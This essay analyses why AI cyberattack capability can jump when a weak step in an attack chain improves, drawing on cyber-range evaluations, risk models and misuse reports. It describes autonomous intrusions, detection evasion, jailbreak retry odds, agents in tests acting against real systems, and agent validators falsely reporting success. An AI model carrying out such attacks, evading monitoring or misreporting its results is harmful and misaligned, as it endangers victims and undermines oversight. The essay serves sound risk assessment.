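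The model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a later piece in which Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on.

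Zhao argues that a horizon curve can't support this conclusion either. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents fail those sooner, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones. The average failure rate across tasks therefore appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. The same curve also fits a rate that rises within each task. To separate these explanations, Zhao looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. On the first version of METR's data, the results for five frontier models are evidence against a failure rate that stays level or falls. On the newer version, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified from the data.

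*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the length and structure of tasks across 10,664 runs by language-model agents. Success fell as tasks got longer, except where the task was trivial for the model. It fell fastest on "cipher" tasks, where one misapplied early edit ruins every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards. This held for every model tested, including the largest, and the structure of the task mattered almost as much as the model's ability. Two attacks that would take a skilled person the same time may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent, depending on whether it can repair an early mistake.

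People seem to be better at such repairs. Ord notes that in METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks that took about an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate, they would succeed on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. He cautions that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

### Retries and detection

So far we have assumed that each step gets only one try. Kremer similarly assumes that extra workers cannot make up for lower skill, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. The one-try assumption is wrong for many digital tasks, because a program can easily try again and tell immediately whether it succeeded. A step that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries.

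An attacker can also repeat the whole chain. At 1.3% per attempt, 55 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Once the weak step succeeds half the time, two attempts are enough. *On Jaggedness* distinguishes cases in which one success is enough, such as a search for a proof that anyone can check, from those in which one failure may be catastrophic. A criminal who will accept any victim needs only one success, so a step that works 2% of the time offers little protection if attempts are nearly free.

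Detection changes this. Suppose each failed try carries a probability d that the defender notices and ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

s = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each try has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and each failure has a 20% chance of being caught and ending the attempt (d = 0.2), the chance of eventual success is 68% rather than nearly 100%. Ten tries reach almost all of that 68%, so further tries add little. The 20% is an assumption, and the true figure will be much higher at a closely monitored bank than on a neglected server.

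Better monitoring reduces risk much more while a model is bad at a step than once it is good at it. With the same 20% risk of detection per failure, a step that works 2% of the time eventually succeeds in 9% of cases, because the attacker usually gets caught first. If the step improves to 50%, it eventually succeeds in 83% of cases. At a detection risk of 1% per failure, even the 2% step eventually succeeds in 67% of cases.

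The 97% figure for ten tries also depends on the failures being independent, and for AI agents they often aren't. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning the model solved the task every time or never. Independent runs would have produced about 60%. If a 30% success rate means that the model can always break into three systems in ten and never into the other seven, trying the same system ten times still gives only a 30% chance of getting in. Trying ten different systems once each gives a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who will accept any target more than one who wants a particular target.

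### What softens the jump

The table shows what happens in the ten-step example when the weak step improves from 0.02 to 0.5, with one assumption changed at a time. "Success" means success at the whole task.

| Version of the chain | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 1.3% | 32% |
| Strong steps always work when the weak one does | 2% | 50% |
| Unlimited retries on the weak step, no detection | 63% | 63% |
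| Unlimited retries on the weak step, 20% detection per failure | 6% | 53% |
| A second way past the weak step that works 30% of the time | 20% | 41% |
| Two more steps that are also at 0.02 and do not improve | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

Steps often succeed or fail together. A company that neglects its software updates may be easy to break into and also easy to move around in. The second row shows the extreme case, in which the strong steps never fail once the weak one has succeeded. This kind of correlation raises both figures but leaves the 25-fold jump unchanged. A noisy success at one step may instead alert the defenders and make later steps harder, so the task succeeds less often than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest.

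If an attacker can retry a weak step freely, getting better at it doesn't make risk jump, because they could already get past it by persisting. The improvement only saves time, for example by cutting the average number of tries from fifty to two. A good alternative route makes the jump smaller. If a group can already get into a network with stolen passwords in three cases out of ten, a new ability to find software flaws helps, but it doesn't supply something that was wholly missing.

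When several steps are equally weak, the jump in success comes only when the last of them improves. If a task has three steps with a 0.02 chance of success and seven with a 0.95 chance, it succeeds about once in 180,000 attempts. Improving one of the three weak steps to 0.5 raises that to about once in 7,000, improving two raises it to 0.3%, and improving all three raises it to almost 9%. If the three skills improve separately, testers have time to notice the first two improvements before the jump. If a single new model improves all three, as is possible when the skills draw on the same underlying ability, the success rate goes from about one in 180,000 to almost 9% in one release.

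Alternative routes and easy retries are good reasons to expect a smaller jump in risk when an AI gains the last missing skill, though they also mean the risk was already higher. Detection is only a partial reason to expect a smaller jump, and correlation between steps is not a reason at all. To judge whether a missing skill matters, a defender has to know how else an attacker could get past that step and what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

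### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

One objection is that sudden jumps are a product of how people measure skill. Researchers have debated this for language models in general. As Morris and colleagues recount, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in 2022, which extrapolation from smaller models could not predict. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these abilities were artefacts of non-linear measures, on which a steady gain in skill does not produce a steady gain in score.

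A made-up test shows how this can happen. Each answer has ten digits, and successive models get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Marked digit by digit, they score 50%, 80% and 95%. If only a fully correct answer counts, they score 0.1%, 11% and 60%, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

The calculation is the same as for the chain, so the objection is correct about skill. Whole-task success can jump because of ordinary progress on one step or on all of them. But for many harms the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. Someone who designs a pathogen but can't grow it infects nobody, and a thief who gets past nine of ten barriers steals nothing. Other damage grows more gradually than the chain implies. For example, an intruder who fails to encrypt a company's files may still have copied its customer records.

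A practical lesson from the debate is that partial scores can give a warning that whole-task scores cannot, but the choice of partial score matters. In the ten-step example, improving the weak step raises the average success rate per step from 86% to 91%, and success at the whole task from 1.3% to 32%. Raising all nine strong steps to 0.99 instead would take the average to 89% and the whole task to only 1.8%. The average rises by a similar amount in both cases, even though improving the weak step raises whole-task success far more. Testers therefore need the score for every step, especially the lowest.

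This affects how testers run the tests. If the sixth step stops a model in 98 runs out of 100, they learn almost nothing about the last four steps. On a cyber range, they can give the model the result of the blocked step and let it continue from there. If it then finishes easily, they know that the blocked step is the only one keeping it from completing the attack.

*On Jaggedness* argues that judging a very jagged system by its worst performance is less cautious than it looks, because the system's other skills will be far beyond human level by the time its weakest skill reaches that level. When a task requires a chain of skills, an evaluator who waits for the weakest one to become adequate gets the warning only when the risk jumps.

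### Risk models that score each step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build the chain into estimates of real risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. To get the probability of success, they divide the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. The attack succeeds only if every tactic does.

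Techniques within a tactic can combine in different ways. Under an "AND" rule, the attacker needs all the listed techniques. Under "OR", any one is enough and the attacker may try them all. Under "CHOICE", any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. Tactics that almost always succeed are not split up, because more detail would hardly change the result. The strong steps in the ten-step example behave the same way.

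The probabilities are hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues base the baseline without AI on historical data, case studies and a review by an expert. To estimate the effect of AI, they ask experts to translate a model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks into a new probability for each step. Nine human experts did this for one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts did it for the rest. Human and simulated experts agreed closely on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers. Neither task set tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access), so the estimates for those steps are extrapolated from other skills.

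In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Modest errors in the estimates compound when they run in the same direction at every step. Suppose an attack has ten steps and experts judge each to be 80% likely to succeed. The attack's overall chance of success is then 11%. If the true figure for each step is 70%, the overall chance is 3%, and if it is 90%, the overall chance is 35%, about twelve times as high.

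The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a check on the estimates. The team replaced three values in a scenario with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to an expert. On all three, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false value. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three values, and the expert knew that some values might be false. Agreement with an expert also does not show that the original estimates were right.

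*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as a more flexible structure. These are diagrams in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. Analysts then don't have to treat the steps as independent, and new evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. They could also ask which AI capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would do most to push the risk past a limit. In the ten-step example, it is the capability needed for the weak step.

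They think this would improve on AI companies' current thresholds, most of which are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe. But they acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts often disagree, and security companies may overstate certain threats to sell their products. Networks that record each step only as a success or a failure also leave out partial successes. There is no record of intolerable AI catastrophes to check the results against, so they suggest asking whether a network would have predicted known incidents from the evidence available beforehand.

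For now, these risk models are better at locating a bottleneck than at forecasting losses. If every estimate is somewhat too high, the total may be badly wrong even though the model correctly identifies the weakest step. The ranking fails when experts misjudge one step much more than the others. That could easily happen with a step on which AI has only just begun to improve, because historical data and older test scores will understate AI's current ability.

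## Single hacking skills and complete intrusions

Cybersecurity testers measure both single steps and whole attacks, and the results can differ widely. In the spring of 2026, the best models solved nearly all of the longest single tasks AISI set them but completed a full simulated attack in only some of their attempts. By December, two newer models were completing an attack on a better-protected simulated target in every attempt.

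### The phases of an intrusion

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion using a seven-stage model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs something that keeps access open, sets up a channel for controlling the machine, and then carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying files. The first computer an attacker reaches often holds little of value, so attackers collect credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity) and use them to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement.

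A capture-the-flag task usually covers one of these stages, most often exploiting a weakness. The designer has already chosen the target, made sure it has a flaw, and hidden a flag that proves success. The solver doesn't have to choose a target from several hundred machines, keep access for days, or avoid notice. In an intrusion, each success must also give the attacker something the next step can use. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who can only read files on a machine when the next step requires running commands on it.

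Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that defenders can learn little from a model's score on hacking puzzles. A model may be very good at taking programs apart, but a company can't tell from this whether it should protect its programs better or change how it responds to incidents. They proposed measuring how much AI reduces the time, labour and expertise an attacker needs at each stage of an attack, and how much easier it makes repeating the attack elsewhere. They drew up seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and looked for the stages at which attackers usually struggle. They compared the method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods.

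They also wrote 50 new challenges covering the stages of an attack and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. It solved 12, but none of the 12 hardest. That score is long out of date, but another of their findings has held up better. The tests available at the time concentrated on discovering and exploiting flaws, and largely neglected how attackers avoid detection and keep their access.

### From puzzles to a 32-step attack

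Mythos Preview had solved 73% of AISI's expert puzzles. In April 2026, AISI also ran it on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 of the 32 steps.

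The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that the failure didn't show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished both ranges. The table includes AISI's results on a third range from December 2026.

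| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weak defences) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps, industrial control) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger defences, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
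| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. The gain on Cooling Tower points the same way and makes chance a less likely explanation.

Such a rise may require only a small improvement per step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes three times in ten would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes six times in ten would succeed at about 98.4%. A developer could easily overlook a gain of about two percentage points, and here it came without a new model release.

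### Token budgets and doubling times

A model's result on a range depends on how much computing the testers pay for, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit. AISI expects that a larger budget would have taken it further, and says that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. An attacker who spends more than the testers did could therefore get better results.

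AISI estimates 80% time horizons for its single hacking tasks with a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. The cap keeps results comparable over the years, but it leads to underestimates of what the models can do.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

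These estimates rest on little data for long tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The earlier estimate is more robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's data on general software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months.

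The gap between single skills and whole attacks is clearest in GPT-5.5, which was close to perfect on the longest single tasks but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, with up to forty times as many tokens. Part of the difference may come from length, because The Last Ones takes people about 20 hours. AISI found a similar gap in an open-weight model it tested in July, which matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on single tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on ranges. So it trailed the best closed models by about four months on single tasks and about seven on complete attacks.

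### A hardened range with no planted route

The Last Ones has a route to full control that its designers built in. AISI wanted its next ranges to be closer to a well-run company's network. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive research, and its network has three separately administered parts and software that automatically looks for malicious activity on individual machines. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

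AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved this cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models received a single objective, control of the research part of the network, and found their own way to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's description of models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Models had not shown this behaviour on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

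Chance can't explain the difference between 23 successes in 23 completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's results. But all the runs attacked the same network, so they show only that the models can reliably defeat that one. Attacking a dozen different networks once each would better test whether the models can defeat most networks like it.

A mistake in the setup also made the test easier. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without login credentials. They could skip the outer machines that an attacker would normally have to break into first, so the result covers only the later phases of an intrusion. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

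### Where agents still get stuck

Several studies from the summer of 2026 looked more closely at the steps where agents fail. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has two sets of tasks. In the first, the agent has to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 real web applications from outside. In the second, it starts with a foothold in each of eight simulated company networks, with 156 machines in total, and has to spread from there. Six AI systems received the same prompts and step limits. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

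More specific hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. In the web tasks, the hints named the pages that contained flaws and, at the most detailed level, the type of flaw. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding where to look, which a puzzle designer usually does for the solver. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed at most of the tasks. The agents missed hidden parts of applications, got different results on repeated runs and stopped partway through longer chains. But they also found real flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including one in a popular open-source program. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish.

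Jiang and colleagues measured how agents perform after they break into a network. They automatically combined known flaws into 1,148 simulated networks, each with one machine to break into and two more to reach from there. Of the runs that got past the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest. If the two remaining steps were independent and equally hard, the agents would have succeeded at each one between 73% and 87% of the time.

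The test by Jiang and colleagues may be easier than it looks because of how they built it. They kept a network only if an AI agent, given instructions for each flaw, had completed the whole chain within an hour, which removed 692 of 1,840 candidates. This filter was necessary to ensure that every network had a solution, but it probably also removed the chains that give AI agents the most trouble.

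*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, gives the most detailed diagnosis. It tested an agent in which one part plans, another runs the commands, and a validator judges whether each step has worked. The agent attempted two lateral-movement scenarios, given either an expert's list of subtasks, a list that the model wrote itself, or only the objective. For the expert's list, the study compared the tokens, retries and time that different models used on the same subtask. The agents struggled mainly with obtaining credentials and moving to other machines. Even with the expert's list, no agent reached the last three of the ten subtasks in the second scenario.

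The validators were also too optimistic. Another model graded how cautious their explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave them 0.92 when they reported a failure but only 0.70 when they reported a success. The validator is the same model as the agent whose work it checks. A false report of success can ruin the steps that follow, because an agent that wrongly believes it has obtained a password will plan around it. After a failure, some agents also reworded the command but kept the mistaken assumption behind it, which Lohrasbi and colleagues count as repetition rather than recovery.

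Their evidence comes from only two scenarios, with no defender, and from late-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. For each combination of model, scenario and mode, the researchers analysed only the run that got furthest, so they can't say how often a problem occurs. Language models made the diagnoses, and the researchers had no human labels to check the scores given to the validators. These limits affect the details more than the main finding, because if the best run got stuck at a step, the others did no better.

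Newer models have closed part of the gap. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the test, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates for single skills, multi-stage scenarios and challenges on real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
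| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, rated easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, rated medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, rated hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, rated elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at two of the three single skills and still failed most of the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 and 15 points higher on those two skills and was more than twice as successful on the scenarios. The chain model predicts this pattern, though better planning could also have contributed. The difficulty ratings, which were people's predictions, were a poor guide to what the models found difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

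### From a range to a real network

In April, AISI listed three reasons why its ranges were easier than real networks. The ranges had no active defenders, didn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms, and had weak targets. Later tests have dealt mainly with the third.

Zero Energy is a harder target, but it is still small and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. It isn't obvious whether these differences together make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, because an unfamiliar cloud service might stop a model but a forgotten server from ten years ago might let it in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn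 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

The machines on the Zero Energy network had automated protection, but neither people nor AI systems responded to alerts. Without a penalty for setting off alerts, a model can try one thing after another until something works. The summer studies suggest that this matters. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested set off honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to reveal intruders, although some agents also altered their attacks to get past a machine's own defences. In Irregular's tests, the evasion score hardly changed between two models that otherwise differed greatly. Rodriguez and colleagues had also found in 2025 that evasion was one of the neglected areas.

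The speed of an attack also matters when defenders are watching. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and ending the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would escape notice 76% of the time. At the median length of 15.4 hours, the figure falls to 45%, and at GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, to 11%. The 5% is an assumption, and a faster attack may be easier to detect in any given hour. But if it isn't, a model can become harder to stop just by working faster, without getting better at hiding.

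Other conditions made the tests harder than a real attack. AISI ran the models without internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. According to Help Net Security, AISI believes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC says that people using AI have recently exploited known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. A criminal may therefore not need a model that can defeat a well-run network.

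Ranges with realistic defenders are also difficult to run safely. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests during the summer after agents with internet access acted against real people and systems. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Tighter controls on internet access make the tests safer but less like a real attack.

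The lack of defenders in Zero Energy gives a small company without a security team no reason to discount the result. A bank whose staff watch its network around the clock has more reason to do so, but how much more is unknown because AISI has not yet published a test of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra against an active security team.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In the April 2025 version, a model is at the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

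The Critical level requires more, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and build working exploits for zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

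On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

The published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by security experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control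 of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular reached a more guarded conclusion. Astra found several zero-days in widely used software and on mobile devices, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser exploit in Irregular's tests worked only because the testers had switched the sandbox off. The results may differ because experts guided OpenAI's assessment, or because the two companies define "hardened" differently. The framework also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The company that makes the model interprets these words and then decides what to do.

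Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, because the models received only a goal and worked out their own methods. It appeared three months after OpenAI's decision. The High model failed every time and the Critical model succeeded every time, so in this case the line between the two levels matched a real difference in what the models could do.

A Critical rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not what the public gets. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and at first it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rephrased request were an independent try, an attacker making ten tries against Astra would still have a 59% chance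 of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including software that screens requests and monitoring of accounts, which put a persistent attacker at risk of being caught.

### Finding flaws to fix them

Defenders can use a single hacking skill on its own. Once a flaw is found, the software's maker only has to repair it, while an attacker has to exploit it, get further into the network and usually avoid notice. Models that were good at finding flaws but poor at complete attacks were therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers who relied on the model for everything. That advantage shrinks as models get better at the other steps.

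The gains for defenders can be large. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that the Mozilla Foundation found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't exact because the models examined different versions, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Two British government pilots have used advanced models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On a smaller scale, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's own engineers used models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform.

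Finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it before an attacker uses it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't be scanned, patched or monitored effectively. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Many organisations will find it difficult to follow. A hospital, for example, can't easily switch off an old machine that it needs every day. Safeguards can also slow defenders down. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and it has given a small group of testers access to the advanced functions before extending access to more defenders.

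## Human attackers who supply what the AI lacks

The agents in the cyber-range tests worked alone, so an attempt ended when they reached a step they couldn't do. A criminal using the same model can do that step personally, pay someone else to do it, or choose victims who can be attacked without it. The danger of a narrow AI skill therefore depends on which other skills its user has or can hire.

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more useful, like a printer and ink, and substitutes if one can replace the other, like butter and margarine. An AI model that breaks into networks can be both to an extortion gang. It substitutes for a specialist the gang would otherwise have to recruit, and it complements the gang's other skills, such as choosing victims who will pay and laundering the money, which earn nothing until somebody breaks in. Someone with none of those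 other skills gains little from the model, while a gang that already employs several good specialists gains mostly speed.

In a paper for CSIS, Musheno calls a capability significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause a given harm, or if it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which people can cause it.

### The same model in three pairs of hands

Suppose an attack has three parts: breaking in, finding and copying valuable data, and profiting from the data without getting caught. Suppose also that a model succeeds at each of the first two parts half the time and is no help with the third. The table uses invented success rates for three attackers, each of whom leaves a part to the model only when the model is better at it.

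| Attacker | Breaking in | Taking the data | Profiting safely | Whole attack without AI | Whole attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.0025% | 1.25% |
| Skilled criminal | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% | 15% |
| State service | 80% | 80% | 90% | 58% | 58% |

With the model's help, the novice becomes 500 times as likely to succeed, but still succeeds only once in 80 attempts. The criminal becomes only five times as likely to succeed, but this adds 12 successes per hundred attempts, compared with about one for the novice. The model seems not to help the state service, whose staff are better than it at everything.

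That changes if the service has more targets than staff. If its people can run 10 operations a year alone, about 6 succeed. If the model takes over the first two parts and lets them run 100, only 22.5% succeed, but that makes 22 or 23 successes. A tester who compared the model's skill with that of the service's experts would conclude that the model adds nothing. Laboratory trials in biology test novices and experts separately for a similar reason.

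### How many more people could attack

An AI system can increase the number of possible attackers even more than it increases any one attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack needs two skills, and a thousand people have both while a million have only the more common one. If an AI system supplies the rarer skill, the number of possible attackers grows from 1,000 to 1,001,000. The system may still score zero on the whole attack when it works alone, because it lacks the more common skill, so a test of end-to-end capability would give no warning.

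Most people who could commit a crime don't. Some would never consider it, some would give up after the first failures, and others would be too afraid of arrest. People who have spent years learning to break into computers are probably more willing and more persistent than people who have just gained the ability, so estimates of the number of attackers should discount newcomers more heavily. The percentages below are assumptions.

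| | Already had both skills | Gain the rarer skill from AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Would consider it | 2%, leaving 20 | 0.5%, leaving 5,000 |
| Would persist through failures | 50%, leaving 10 | 10%, leaving 500 |
| Would accept the risk of arrest | 50%, leaving 5 | 20%, leaving 100 |

The number of active attackers rises from 5 to 105, which is 21 times as many rather than a thousand. The increase is smaller because newcomers are less likely to attack than people who already had both skills. A discount that applied equally to both groups would leave the thousandfold ratio unchanged. If a newcomer is r times as likely to attack as a person who already had both skills, the number of attackers grows by a factor of 1 + 1,000r. Here r is 0.02, but the number would double even if r were 0.001.

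Harm may grow less than the number of attackers, because newcomers will often be less competent and may succeed only against badly protected victims. It may also grow more, if each attacker can handle more victims than before. Companies have reported examples of both.

### Extortion and fraud in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

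The criminal wrote standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code looked for vulnerable organisations, helped to break in, copied data, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The AI did some of the more common work as well as the rarer work, so the two-skill example looks conservative in this respect. The criminal supplied the purpose, the methods and the willingness to keep going from one victim to the next.

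In the same report, Anthropic describes North Korean operatives who obtained remote jobs at technology companies to earn money for the regime. Such operatives used to need extensive technical training, but the ones Anthropic found appeared unable to do basic technical tasks, or even to communicate professionally, without AI. The state supplied the recruits and the organisation, while Claude replaced much of the training. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the report, also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, a type of program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The buyers could use the program without knowing how to write it, and the seller did not need to know how to run an attack.

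### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

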